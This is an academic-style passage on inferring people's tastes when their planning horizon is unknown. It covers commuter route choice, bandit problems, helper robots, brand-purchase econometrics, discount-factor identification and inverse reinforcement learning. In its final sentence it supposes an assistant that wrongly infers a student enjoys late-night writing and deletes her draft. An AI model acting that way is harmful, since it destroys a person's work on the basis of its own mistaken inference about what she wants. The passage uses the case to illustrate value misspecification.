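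False expectations would explain the behaviour just as well. If commuters had expected to save one second a day instead of 40, the £380 would shrink to £9.50. Larcom and colleagues suggest that people may have been too pessimistic about other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, concludes only that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain what the commuters did, so there may have been several causes.

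There is direct evidence that commuters were poorly informed. The Underground map shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Larcom and colleagues cite a calculation that real and mapped distances have a correlation of only 0.22. In most of their comparisons, the strike changed behaviour more among people whose part of the map was more distorted. Commuters on slow lines also seem to have been more likely to switch. But a bad map explains only why people were wrong at first. Anyone who knew the map was unreliable and expected to travel for years had more reason to try another route.

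Habit could have kept commuters from trying other routes before the strike. Hudja and Woods's subjects tended to choose whichever box they had chosen last, and a commuter with the same tendency would stay on her route until something made her change. The new routes were probably not habits, because two days is too little time to form one. One commuter from Sydenham to Canary Wharf alternated between her old station and the one she had found during the strike before settling on the new one, as though comparing them.

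Asking commuters how long they expected to keep the same journey could separate these causes. Among people who plan far ahead, those who expected to keep it for years should have tried more routes than those about to move house. Among people who plan only a week ahead, or who travel by habit, the expected time should make no difference. The travel-card records don't include this information.

### Tastes that nobody learns

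Commuters want to save time and are unsure which route does so, but people can also be unsure of their own tastes. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig describe an agent, Alice, who is born not knowing what she likes. To make learning as easy for her as they can, they assume that she learns exactly how much she likes a good by trying it properly once, never forgets, and plans her whole life optimally. She still never learns some of her tastes, because each trial uses up money she could have spent on something she already likes, and the possible benefit of learning is finite.

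The experiment used fictitious fruits so that subjects had no existing tastes for them. In each round, subjects divided a small budget between bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, and whichever of ten fruits were on sale. They began with a rough guess of each fruit's value, which the software replaced with the true value once they bought a unit.

Suppose she guesses that one fruit is worth 55 points and knows only that its true value is equally likely to be anywhere within 25 points of that. Buying one unit instead of bread loses her an expected 10 points. There is a 30 per cent chance that the fruit is worth more than bread, in which case the average difference is 7.5 points. The expected gain is therefore 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 points for every unit she could buy later. If she can afford three units a round and the fruit is on sale half the time, the trial is worthwhile if at least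 three rounds remain after it. If the fruit is on sale in only a quarter of rounds, she needs six. With twice the budget and the more common fruit, she needs two. If she guessed 45 instead, with the original budget and the more common fruit, she would need more than 50 rounds, so even a perfect planner would not try the fruit in a 20-round game.

By the same logic, people in the model are less likely to learn a taste if they are impatient, poor, averse to risk or near the end of their lives. The goods they never learn to like tend to be expensive or rare, to come only in large quantities, or to have looked unpromising from the start.

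Alice's remaining mistakes also become more pessimistic as she gets older. If she expects too much of a fruit, she buys it and finds out, but if she expects too little, she may never buy it. An observer who sees her ignore a fruit for years therefore has more reason to think she is underrating it than overrating it.

The experiment was completed online by 646 people, who played games of 10 or 20 rounds. Of those with 10 rounds, 26 per cent discovered every fruit that was better than bread, compared with 58 per cent of those with 20. In both groups, about a third of subjects tried every fruit guessed to be better than bread but still missed one that really was. They had no obvious reason to try anything else, so they could have kept making the same mistaken choices indefinitely.

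The experiment also gives mixed evidence on planning horizons. After the start, subjects with 20 rounds tried new fruits faster than subjects with 10, and by round ten they had tried more of them, which suggests that they took the length of the game into account. But in the first round, which offers the cleanest comparison, the subjects with 10 rounds tried more of the available fruits, the opposite of what good planning implies. Carelessness also played a part. In the last round, when learning could no longer help them, about a third of subjects still didn't choose the basket that looked best given their own information.

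### Giving up on the better arm after planning well

Alice leaves some goods untried. When payoffs are random, a perfect planner can also try the better option, have bad luck and never choose it again. Economists have studied such two-armed bandit problems since at least Rothschild (1974), and *Preference Discovery* cites Brezzi and Lai's (2000) proof that discounting makes learning in bandit problems incomplete.

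Suppose a familiar arm always pays 0.5. An unfamiliar one pays either 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. The game never ends, and the player has a discount factor of 0.9. Each loss on the unfamiliar arm multiplies her odds that its chance of paying is 0.7 by 3/7, and each win multiplies them by 7/3. Her best policy is to pull it until her losses outnumber her wins by two. At that point the probability that it is the better kind is only 16 per cent, and the possible benefit of another pull no longer outweighs the expected loss.

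After that she never leaves the familiar arm. If the unfamiliar arm is good, the chance that her losses will at some point exceed her wins by two is (3/7)², or 18 per cent. The table compares her with a more patient planner and with a one-step planner who starts on the unfamiliar arm and stays there when the two arms look equal.

| Player | Gives up when losses lead by | Chance of abandoning a good arm for ever |
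|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | 1 | 43% |
| Optimal planner, discount factor 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| Optimal planner, discount factor 0.99 | 4 | 3% |

Patience makes the mistake rarer but does not eliminate it. An observer who sees only that a player has settled on the familiar arm can't tell which row she belongs to. He would learn more from her earlier pulls, because a single loss is enough to drive the one-step planner away.

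This example also shows that switching after a strike doesn't prove people had searched too little. Suppose players with a discount factor of 0.9, who have searched optimally and given up on the unfamiliar arm, are forced to pull it once more. About 6 per cent of them will win, carry on and never go back. That is close to the share of London commuters who switched. The evidence that commuters searched too little is therefore the £380, not the number who changed their routes.

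### A helper who supplies the exploration

A strike makes people explore by accident. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study what a helper could achieve by deliberately making people explore. In each round, a person suggests which arm to pull. The helper, which they imagine as a robot, sees the suggestion and pulls either that arm or another one. The person then sees which arm the helper pulled and the reward, but the helper never sees any rewards.

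The task is easy if the person already knows what she likes and only makes random slips. The helper can simply pull whichever arm she has suggested most often. If her suggestions are independent from round to round and she suggests the best arm a share f* of the time, the total expected loss, however long the game lasts, is at most

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm. For any other arm *i*, μᵢ is its average payoff and fᵢ is its share of suggestions, and the sum runs over all these other arms. If two arms pay 0.7 and 0.5 on average and a person picks the better one 80 per cent of the time, the limit is a single point.

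The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. For example, a greedy learner always suggests the arm with the best average so far. If she has a familiar arm that pays 0.5 and an unfamiliar one that pays 70 per cent of the time, and her first pull of the unfamiliar arm fails, she starts to suggest the familiar one. Once the helper pulls it too, she learns nothing new, so she keeps suggesting it and its lead in the count grows. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this can stay on the worse arm for ever. The helper has made the same mistake as the optimal-agent observer, and has acted on it in a way that prevents the person from finding out she was wrong.

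A helper can avoid this by exploring on her behalf. It reserves some rounds for trying each arm, and these rounds become steadily rarer but never stop. In all other rounds it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. With two arms, for example, it might pull the unfamiliar arm in rounds 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and the familiar arm in the round after each. The reserved rounds would make up about 2 per cent of the first 10,000. Her average for each arm gets closer to the true value, so she suggests the best arm more often, and the share of rounds in which the helper pulls a worse arm falls towards zero.

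Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who suggests the arm with the highest average to date more often than any other arm. The helper doesn't have to know the person's planning horizon or utilities. But the person must respond to what she is shown, and someone who repeats her last choice regardless of how it turned out may not. The guarantee also concerns the very long run, so we can't use it to predict how many bad dinners the woman would have to eat first.

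Chan and colleagues trained helpers that could either act or let the person act. A helper that modeled the person as still learning her tastes first explored for her, then watched what she chose, and then used what it had found out. A helper trained to assist someone who already knew her tastes did not explore. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, a later variant, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) also let the helper see the rewards and used a model of the person's risk aversion to correct for it.

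People who learn well on their own can be harder to help than people who learn less well. A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the same arm again if it has just paid and a different one if it hasn't. If one arm pays 60 per cent of the time and another pays 40 per cent, she will, by herself, spend two rounds in five on the worse one, however long she plays. But a helper can tell from each suggestion whether the last pull paid, and so can run the best possible bandit strategy as if it had seen the payoffs itself. The helper learns much less from a person who keeps suggesting the arm with the best average.

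### Crowds that read each other's reviews

A group can fail to explore even when none of its members has made a planning mistake. A tourist who will eat in a town only once has no later dinners to improve, so she reasonably goes to the restaurant with the best reviews. If she tried a less familiar place, the benefit would go to the tourists who come after her.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a long line of such customers. Each one sees every earlier result, chooses one of two arms, adds her result to the record and leaves. Each arm has a few reviews before the first customer arrives.

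Suppose that one restaurant pleases 70 per cent of its diners and another pleases 60 per cent. Each starts with two reviews, each either good or bad, and every diner goes to the restaurant with the higher share of good reviews, tossing a coin if the shares are equal. Even if the line of diners never ends, the chance that none of them ever enters the better restaurant is about 20 per cent. This happens most often when the better restaurant starts with one good review and one bad one, while the other starts well and its share of good reviews always stays above 50 per cent. Sometimes diners do try the better restaurant, but have bad luck and then abandon it.

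Banihashem and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general. If the two arms are close in quality and each begins with N₀ reviews, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better arm is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the initial reviews only halves that minimum, as long as the difference in quality stays small compared with 1/√N₀. When nobody chooses the better arm, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas a good bandit algorithm keeps it to roughly the logarithm of that number.

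The result also applies to customers who are not greedy. A customer may rate an arm anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of reviews and a larger η allows a wider range. The failure still occurs with pessimists, who rate each arm at the bottom of this range, but is less likely with optimists, who rate it at the top. With η = 0.5, an optimist rates a restaurant with one good review out of two at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one with 60 per cent good reviews out of 200 at 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, so she tries the less familiar place. If both of its reviews had been bad, she would have rated it at only 0.5 and chosen the other restaurant. Even a small share of optimists can help everyone else a great deal, because all later customers read their reviews.

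Longer visits would also help. Suppose a line of players in the chocolate problem share the same tastes, value chocolate at 8 and can see what earlier players found. If each plays only once, nobody tries the unknown arm, and to an observer the line looks like one player with a planning bound of 1. If each plays twice and plans both trials, the first player tries the unknown arm because 8 is below her threshold of 9.2, and everyone after her can see what she found.

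Popularity can be a misleading sign of quality. If a thousand people eat at the worse of two restaurants, most of them may be responding to the same few early reviews rather than judging it independently. Popularity can be more reliable when customers differ. Banihashem and colleagues cite work showing that greedy choice, where each person picks whatever currently looks best, performs well if people's circumstances vary enough and some other strong assumptions hold, because somebody then always has her own reason to choose the neglected option. Where customers are much alike, an observer would do better to find people who have eaten at both restaurants and see where they go next.

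## Brand purchases: why utility and patience are hard to separate

Market researchers can track the same households' purchases week after week, and economists have long used these records to estimate what people like. As with the woman and the green curry, a household that always buys the same detergent may strongly prefer it, or may not plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of trying another brand. An economist who models the household's choices therefore also has to assume how far ahead it looks.

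### Two models of the same detergent purchases

Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, fitted two models to Nielsen scanner data on detergent. In both, shoppers are unsure how good each brand is. They start with an expectation and update it by Bayes' rule when they use the brand or see an advertisement for it. Both kinds of signal are noisy. For example, a cleaning product may remove a household's usual stains but fail on others (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013, *Learning Models*). If the variance of a shopper's initial belief about a brand equals the variance of a single experience with it, one purchase halves the belief's variance and three reduce it to a quarter of its starting value.

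In the first model, the shopper buys whichever brand has the highest expected utility on that trip. In the second, she also counts later trips:

total value of a brand = expected utility now + β × expected value of later trips

Here β is the discount factor. Buying an unfamiliar brand raises the last term by the value of information, which Ching and colleagues call the gain from trial. Unlike in the chocolate problem, this gain includes a benefit even if the new brand turns out to be worse, because she learns how much cheaper it must be before it is worth buying.

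Risk aversion, by contrast, may keep a shopper with a familiar brand even when she plans well, because she prefers it to an unfamiliar brand of the same expected quality.

The forward-looking model fitted the purchases better by the usual statistical measures, but the two models led to similar estimates of shoppers' tastes and similar marketing recommendations. In the chocolate problem, by contrast, the estimate depended heavily on the assumed planning bound. One likely reason for the difference is that most households had bought detergent for years and had little left to learn. Shoppers gain less from trying a brand as they become more experienced, and the two models make the same predictions for someone who already knows every brand.

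The better fit doesn't show that households plan far ahead, either. In such models, researchers usually assume that shoppers plan up to a date so long after the data end that moving it makes no difference. The comparison was therefore between planning for one trip and planning for practically all of them. The second model might also have fitted better than the first if households had looked only three trips ahead.

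Ching and colleagues add that raw purchase records can't show how risk-averse shoppers are or how much they gain from trying a new brand. A shopper who seldom tries new brands may dislike risk strongly and value information highly, or may dislike risk only slightly and give no thought to later trips. Only the rest of the model can separate these two explanations.

### Taste, habit or incomplete learning

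A household may also keep buying a brand because earlier purchases have made it like the brand more. Economists call any such effect of one purchase on the next structural state dependence, and differences in taste are easy to mistake for it. Suppose half of all households buy brand A on 90 per cent of their trips and the rest buy it on 10 per cent, and no purchase affects any later one. Households that bought A last time will buy it again 82 per cent of the time, while the others will buy it only 18 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that all households have the same tastes will wrongly conclude that buying A is strongly habit-forming.

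A sale can help distinguish the explanations, as the strike did for London's commuters. Suppose a price cut draws a household from brand A to brand B, and then the old price returns. A household with a stable taste for A goes straight back to it. One that forms habits will buy B more often than before for a while. One that is still learning stays with B only if B was better than it expected. A household that is learning also learns most from its first box, whereas a habit could still grow stronger with the twentieth. A household may also repeat its last choice to avoid the effort of comparing brands. If so, a prominent display of the rival brand should make it more likely to switch.

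Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that past purchases still affected brand choice after they had allowed for flexible differences in taste. Temporary tastes that last for several trips did not explain the pattern either. The researchers concluded that their data were consistent with only one of the three explanations they compared: loyalty created by earlier purchases, rather than the effort of searching or learning.

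This finding is weak evidence about households that have never tried another brand, because a model with flexible tastes will attribute their behaviour to taste even if they have never planned beyond the next shopping trip. Evidence against learning has to come mainly from households that switch brands.

Erdem and Keane's results seem to favour learning instead. In their model, only the number of times a household has used a brand matters, whereas a common alternative gives more weight to recent purchases, as one would expect from habit. The learning model fitted better and made better predictions about data not used to fit it. But this does not rule out habit, which might follow some other formula.

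*Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity* (Osborne, 2007) models learning together with other links between purchases, again for laundry detergent. The results suggest that consumers have very similar expectations of how well a new product will suit them before they try it. If so, differences in pessimism can't explain why some households try a new detergent and others don't, although all of them could be too pessimistic.

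All these estimates depend on what households did before the records began. A household that likes a brand has probably bought it often already, and ignoring this usually exaggerates the effect of past purchases. Erdem and Keane had three years of data, but they used the first two only to estimate each household's starting point for the third. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that popular simple corrections could bias the estimated effect of past purchases by as much as a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records.

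If the woman in the restaurant is loyal in this sense, she likes the curry best, but only because she has eaten it for a year. She might have become just as fond of the duck had she ordered that instead. The waiter would be right that she prefers the curry now, but wrong to think she would prefer it whatever she had eaten first.

### A two-trip example

Even an observer who could rule out habit and knew exactly what shoppers believed might be unable to work out both their tastes and their discount factor. This is a general problem with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person picks one of several options in each period and considers how the choice will affect later periods.

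Suppose, with invented numbers, that many identical shoppers each have two trips left. On each trip they buy either a familiar brand or a new one. The new brand is equally likely to be good or bad, and anyone who buys it on the first trip finds out which. Choices follow the softmax rule with α = 1, and the familiar brand always has a utility of 0.

On the last trip there is no future to consider, so the observer can calculate the new brand's utility directly from the shares, as the logarithm of the ratio of the new brand's share to the familiar brand's share.

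| What the shopper knows on the last trip | Share buying the familiar brand | Utility of the new brand | Value of the last trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new brand is good | 20% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| The new brand is bad | 90% | −2.20 | 0.11 |
| She has not tried it | 60% | −0.41 | 0.51 |

The last column gives the average utility shoppers gain from having both brands to choose from instead of only the familiar one. Under the softmax rule, this gain is minus the logarithm of the familiar brand's share, so it is larger when shoppers choose the other brand more often.

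If a shopper tries the new brand on the first trip, the expected value of her last trip is 0.86, the average of 1.61 and 0.11. If she doesn't try it, the last trip is worth 0.51, so trying the new brand adds 0.35.

Now suppose that 52 per cent buy the familiar brand on the first trip. The logarithm of 48/52 is −0.08, so the total value of the new brand is 0.08 below that of the familiar one. If u is the utility of the new brand on the first trip,

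−0.08 = u + β × 0.35

This is one equation with two unknowns. For every discount factor, some utility satisfies it:

| Assumed discount factor (β) | Inferred utility of the new brand on the first trip (u) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | −0.41 |

All three rows predict the same purchases on both trips, so data on more shoppers would not distinguish them. An observer who assumes that shoppers ignore the future concludes that they are almost indifferent between the brands, while one who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers a preference for the familiar brand about five times as strong. If shoppers do ignore the future, the second observer has made the same mistake as the optimal-agent observer in the chocolate problem.

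### What the general result assumes

Rust (1994) showed that such models are not identified in general, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much the choices leave undetermined. Their main proof uses two periods and a finite number of situations that the observer can distinguish. It assumes that utility is the sum of a fixed part, which depends on the situation, and a random part. The random parts in the two periods are assumed to be independent, given the situation and choice in the first period. The proof also assumes that people know the true probabilities of what follows each choice.

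Under these conditions, an observer has to fix four things before inferring anyone's tastes: the discount factor, the distribution of the random part, the present utility of one reference option, and the value of that option in the second period. Exactly one set of utilities for the other options then fits the data, but fixing the four things differently gives another set that fits equally well. Magnac and Thesmar note that Manski (1993) had already proved a special case, in which any model of people who plan ahead has an equivalent in which they ignore the future.

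In the two-trip example, setting the familiar brand's utility to 0 throughout supplies the last two items, but it also rules out habit. If buying the familiar brand on the first trip adds 0.2 to its utility on the last, the last-trip advantage of having tried the new brand falls from 0.35 to 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same purchases then imply that the new brand's first-trip utility is −0.22 instead of −0.41.

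The assumption that people know the true probabilities matters just as much, because some real shoppers may resemble the pessimist in the chocolate problem.

### Fixing the discount factor in advance

Abbring and Daljord (2020) write in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* that researchers usually deal with the problem by setting the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95. Others assume a particular formula for utility that lets them estimate the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord object that both approaches often lack an economic justification, and cite a review which found that estimated discount factors vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice.

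The effect of a discount factor of 0.95 also depends on the period it covers. If it applies to a year, next week's shopping counts almost as much as today's. If it applies to a week, a benefit a year away keeps only 7 per cent of its value.

The discount factor that researchers assume directly affects the tastes they report. Suppose the chocolate problem never ends and the second arm never changes. If a player refuses the unknown arm, an observer who assumes her discount factor is 0.95 will conclude that chocolate is worth more than 17.9 to her. He will conclude that it is worth more than 9.2 if he assumes a discount factor of 0.5, and more than 6 if he assumes 0.

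As long as nothing in the market changes, this doesn't harm his predictions. But suppose the shop in the two-trip example announces that it will stop selling the new brand after the first trip, so trying it no longer has any future benefit. The observer who assumed a discount factor of 0 expects the familiar brand's share to stay at 52 per cent, while the one who assumed 0.95 expects it to rise to 60 per cent.

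### Changing the future but not the present

The announcement would also show which observer was right. It doesn't change the new brand itself on the first trip, so any change in that trip's purchases must come from the change in the future. The test assumes that two choices have the same present utility but different later consequences, which economists call an exclusion restriction. The observer then compares how people respond to the two choices.

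If the familiar brand's share rose to 60 per cent, the observer could infer that the new brand's utility was −0.41 and the discount factor 0.94. If the share did not move, the inferred discount factor would be 0. The estimate is sensitive to the share before the announcement. If that share had been 54 per cent instead of 52, a rise to 60 would imply a discount factor of only 0.71.

Like an announcement, a final period can let an observer separate utility from patience. If an untried brand has the same utility on both trips, the observer can infer that utility from the choice on the last trip, then use the choice on the first to find the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord trace this argument to a study of mobile phone plans. The Horizon Task applies the same principle in the laboratory.

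Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find such changes. Abbring and Daljord discuss an example from a study of American drug insurance by Finkelstein, Einav and Schrimpf (2015). Patients paid 25 per cent of any additional cost while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost until their spending reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510, while one who plans ahead and is close to that limit late in the year starts to cut back before reaching it. But a patient who doesn't know about the limit also won't cut back early, so the test needs an assumption about what patients know.

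Rossi (2018) found that drivers who collect reward points on petrol bought it more often as their points accumulated. If a full tank is equally useful whatever the number of points, the increase must come from the approaching reward. But if drivers also enjoyed watching their points get closer to the target, the increase would be weaker evidence about their patience.

### When several discount factors fit

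Abbring and Daljord prove that one exclusion restriction usually narrows the discount factor to a finite number of possible values, leaving aside values very close to 1. They also prove that more than one value may remain, although researchers have often supposed that one restriction is enough to determine the discount factor.

A simple offer shows how this can happen. Suppose that buying a brand today brings a £10 coupon for the next trip and an £8 charge on the trip after that. To a shopper with discount factor β, these are worth

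10β − 8β²

If she responds as though the offer were worth £3 today, her discount factor could be 0.5 or 0.75. The higher factor gives more weight to the coupon, but also to the charge. In one of Abbring and Daljord's own examples, the two solutions are much farther apart, at 0.34 and 0.95. A reward three steps away gets 4 per cent of its full weight under the first discount factor and 86 per cent under the second.

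Even a complete lack of response may not prove that a person ignores the future. If the charge were £12, the offer would be worth nothing to a shopper whether their discount factor was 0 or 0.83.

Some problems do have a single solution. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the manager, Harold Zurcher, decides when to replace each engine. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so what happens afterward doesn't depend on how far the bus had run. This removes the terms that could otherwise produce several solutions. But the observer must still find two mileages at which the old engine costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this is plausible here.

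A second exclusion restriction can also help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the first restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, while the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. When they add sampling error to the choices, the solutions become 0.25 and 0.68 for one restriction and 0.16 and 0.91 for the other. The closest match between the two restrictions is now 0.25 and 0.16, which would suggest that the person is impatient, although the true value is 0.90. Abbring and Daljord therefore recommend methods that estimate the whole set of possible discount factors.

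Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can contradict them. Without one, a dynamic discrete choice model can fit any pattern of choices. But with the £10 coupon and £8 charge, no discount factor makes the offer worth more than about £3.13. If shoppers responded as though it were worth £4, at least one of the observer's assumptions would have to be wrong.

### A short horizon or a low discount factor

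Abbring and Daljord assume in their results that people discount by the same factor at every step, although they note that studies often reject this in favour of a bias towards the present. A person with a short planning horizon also violates the assumption. An observer could look for either pattern by measuring how strongly someone responds to a reward at several distances in the future.

Suppose a driver needs several more petrol purchases to earn a £10 reward, and her planning horizon is three purchases. She ignores the reward when it is five purchases away and counts it in full when it is two away. An observer who inferred a discount factor per purchase from each response would get 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If she instead had a constant discount factor of 0.8, he would get 0.8 at both distances. If she were a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the factor would fall rather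 than rise as the reward got closer, from about 0.70 at five purchases away to 0.58 at two.

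## Algorithms that infer rewards when the horizon is unknown

A player can take a small prize now or walk ten steps to a larger one, and she takes the small one. If γ is her discount factor, an algorithm that infers rewards learns only that

utility of small prize ≥ γ¹⁰ × utility of large prize

To get any further, the algorithm needs a value for γ, and the conclusion depends heavily on which value it uses.

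| Assumed discount factor | Least the small prize can be worth, as a share of the large one | If the large prize is worth 100, the small one is worth at least | If the small prize is worth 10, the large one is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 90 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 35 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,240 |

Suppose the prizes are worth 40 and 100 to her, and her discount factor is 0.9. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 will infer that the small prize is worth at least 90. If she plans fewer than ten steps ahead, her choice gives no information about the large prize's value.

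Algorithms that infer rewards usually take the discount factor as given, as economists do when they estimate tastes from brand purchases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) say that researchers typically choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell which factor produced a given set of choices.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

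Skalse and Abate asked how much a wrong assumption matters when data are unlimited. They imagined an algorithm that knows an agent's policy exactly, including the probability of each action in each situation, and infers a reward from it by inverse planning. In their 2023 paper, an inferred reward is good enough if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

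An algorithm that assumes softmax choice can have the wrong α and still meet the stricter standard, because α only stretches or shrinks the differences in utility. It meets the looser standard even if the noise has a different form, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. This guarantee doesn't cover a short-sighted agent, such as the player who values chocolate at 8 and plans one trial at a time, because she takes the worse arm almost every time. An algorithm that assumes perfect choice has no such tolerance for error.

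None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate explain why with an example that has three places and two routes. In a version with invented numbers, a player can go straight to an exit or pass through a middle room on the way. The two rows below show different rewards she might have.

| | Going straight to the exit | Entering the middle room | Leaving it for the exit | Value of the detour at γ = 0.9 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.89 |
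|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5.60 | 5.56 |
| Reward B | 5 | −88 | 104 | 5.60 | 4.56 |

Reward B subtracts 90 when she enters the room and adds 100 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel. Researchers call this kind of change to a reward potential shaping.

Suppose her discount factor is 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.89. She behaves the same way under both rewards, so the algorithm infers the same reward in both cases. But at 0.89, the best route is the detour under reward A and the straight one under reward B, so the inferred reward must be wrong for at least one of them. Judging it at 0.9 doesn't help, because many rewards fit her behaviour equally well at 0.89 but lead to different behaviour at 0.9, and the algorithm can choose any of them.

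Skalse and Abate (2023) supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that idea in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a measure of distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, and actions affect what happens next, no algorithm based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between most pairs of rewards.

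This result describes the worst case, which in the example depends on large rewards. For an error of 0.01 to change the choice of route, reward B had to contain a loss of 88 followed by a gain of 104. For an error of 0.001, those numbers would have to be about ten times as large. If the algorithm is restricted to rewards between 0 and 10, an error of 0.01 changes the value of a reward one step away by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might avoid their result, provided the limits don't exclude the true reward.

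Such limits don't help with large errors. The small prize was worth 40 but appeared to be worth at least 90, and none of the numbers was extreme. For a short-sighted person, the size of the error in the assumed horizon probably matters more than the fact that even a tiny error removes the guarantee.

Skalse and Abate proved a matching result for algorithms that use an incorrect model of where actions lead, again however small the error. An agent with false beliefs causes the same problem, because she plans for a world that differs from the one in the algorithm's model.

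The 2024 paper also raises the question of whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounters. A loss and a later gain can still cancel for them over a single step. With k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half, so a loss of 50 on entering the room cancels a gain of 100 on leaving it. But if the player makes her choice one step earlier, the loss counts for 25 and the gain for 33, so they no longer cancel. Observing a hyperbolic discounter's choices at several distances can therefore reveal offsetting rewards that would stay hidden with an exponential discounter.

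### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An algorithm could avoid choosing a discount factor by learning how the person plans at the same time as what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both. A planner applied to a reward produces a policy. The five planner-reward pairs below each explain why a player takes chocolate ten times in a row.

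| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans over all ten trials | Chocolate is worth 17 and champagne 20 |
| Plans one trial at a time | Chocolate is worth 8 and champagne 20 |
| Always takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she did, 0 for anything else |
| Makes its expected total as low as possible | Chocolate is worth −17 and champagne −20 |
| Takes chocolate whatever the reward | Anything |

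The third pair can explain any behaviour. A woman who saves for thirty years to buy a house could be a greedy planner who enjoys each deposit. No policy, however patient, can prove that the person looked beyond the next step. The last pair gives the shortest proof of the general result, because a planner that always returns the observed policy is compatible with every reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument.

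Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations also fails to exclude the last three pairs, even though they look contrived. Suppose the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program for it. A planner and a reward together generate the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The third and fifth pairs need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A true account of how a person plans might need a much longer program.

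The observer therefore has to make an assumption that doesn't come from the choices. Shah and colleagues consider three. The first is that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This makes it harder to explain her behaviour with a memorised policy, because the planner also has to work in new surroundings. It doesn't exclude the fourth pair, since someone who minimises the negative of a reward always acts like someone who maximises the reward. To exclude that pair, they assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks.

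An observer who knows some of a player's rewards can use them to estimate her discount factor. Suppose two prizes are worth 40 and 100 to her. She waits for the larger one when it is eight steps away, but takes the smaller one when it is nine steps away. Her discount factor must then be between about 0.89 and 0.90. If she later takes an unfamiliar prize over one worth 100 that is ten steps away, the observer can conclude that the unfamiliar prize is worth at least 32 to her. If he had assumed a discount factor of 0.99, he would have concluded that it was worth at least 90.

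The observer still assumes that she discounts in the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Kim and colleagues' evidence that people adjust how far they plan is another reason to doubt it. Assuming that she is close to optimal is riskier for this question, because it leads the observer to favour the kind of explanation that misled him in the chocolate problem.

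### Teaching a network how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's way of planning from examples. The network receives a map and a reward and returns a policy. In one version, the researchers first train it on tasks with known rewards until its policies match those of the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour the algorithm learns from. They then keep the network fixed and adjust the reward in each new task until the network's policy matches what the demonstrator did. In the other version, no rewards are known, and the researchers push the network towards optimal planning while it learns.

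The demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. They moved around a grid of good and bad squares, and each move could carry them sideways by chance. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Others were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead, so it went straight to a nearby reward and never considered the best one on the map.

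Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. The network only approximates planning, and an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

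Better networks could reduce the planning errors, and networks have improved a great deal since 2019. But the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described would remain even with perfect computation and unlimited data.

Choosing a bias by hand can also lead an algorithm to infer the wrong rewards. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that treats her as a hyperbolic discounter might decide that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant that acted on this could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

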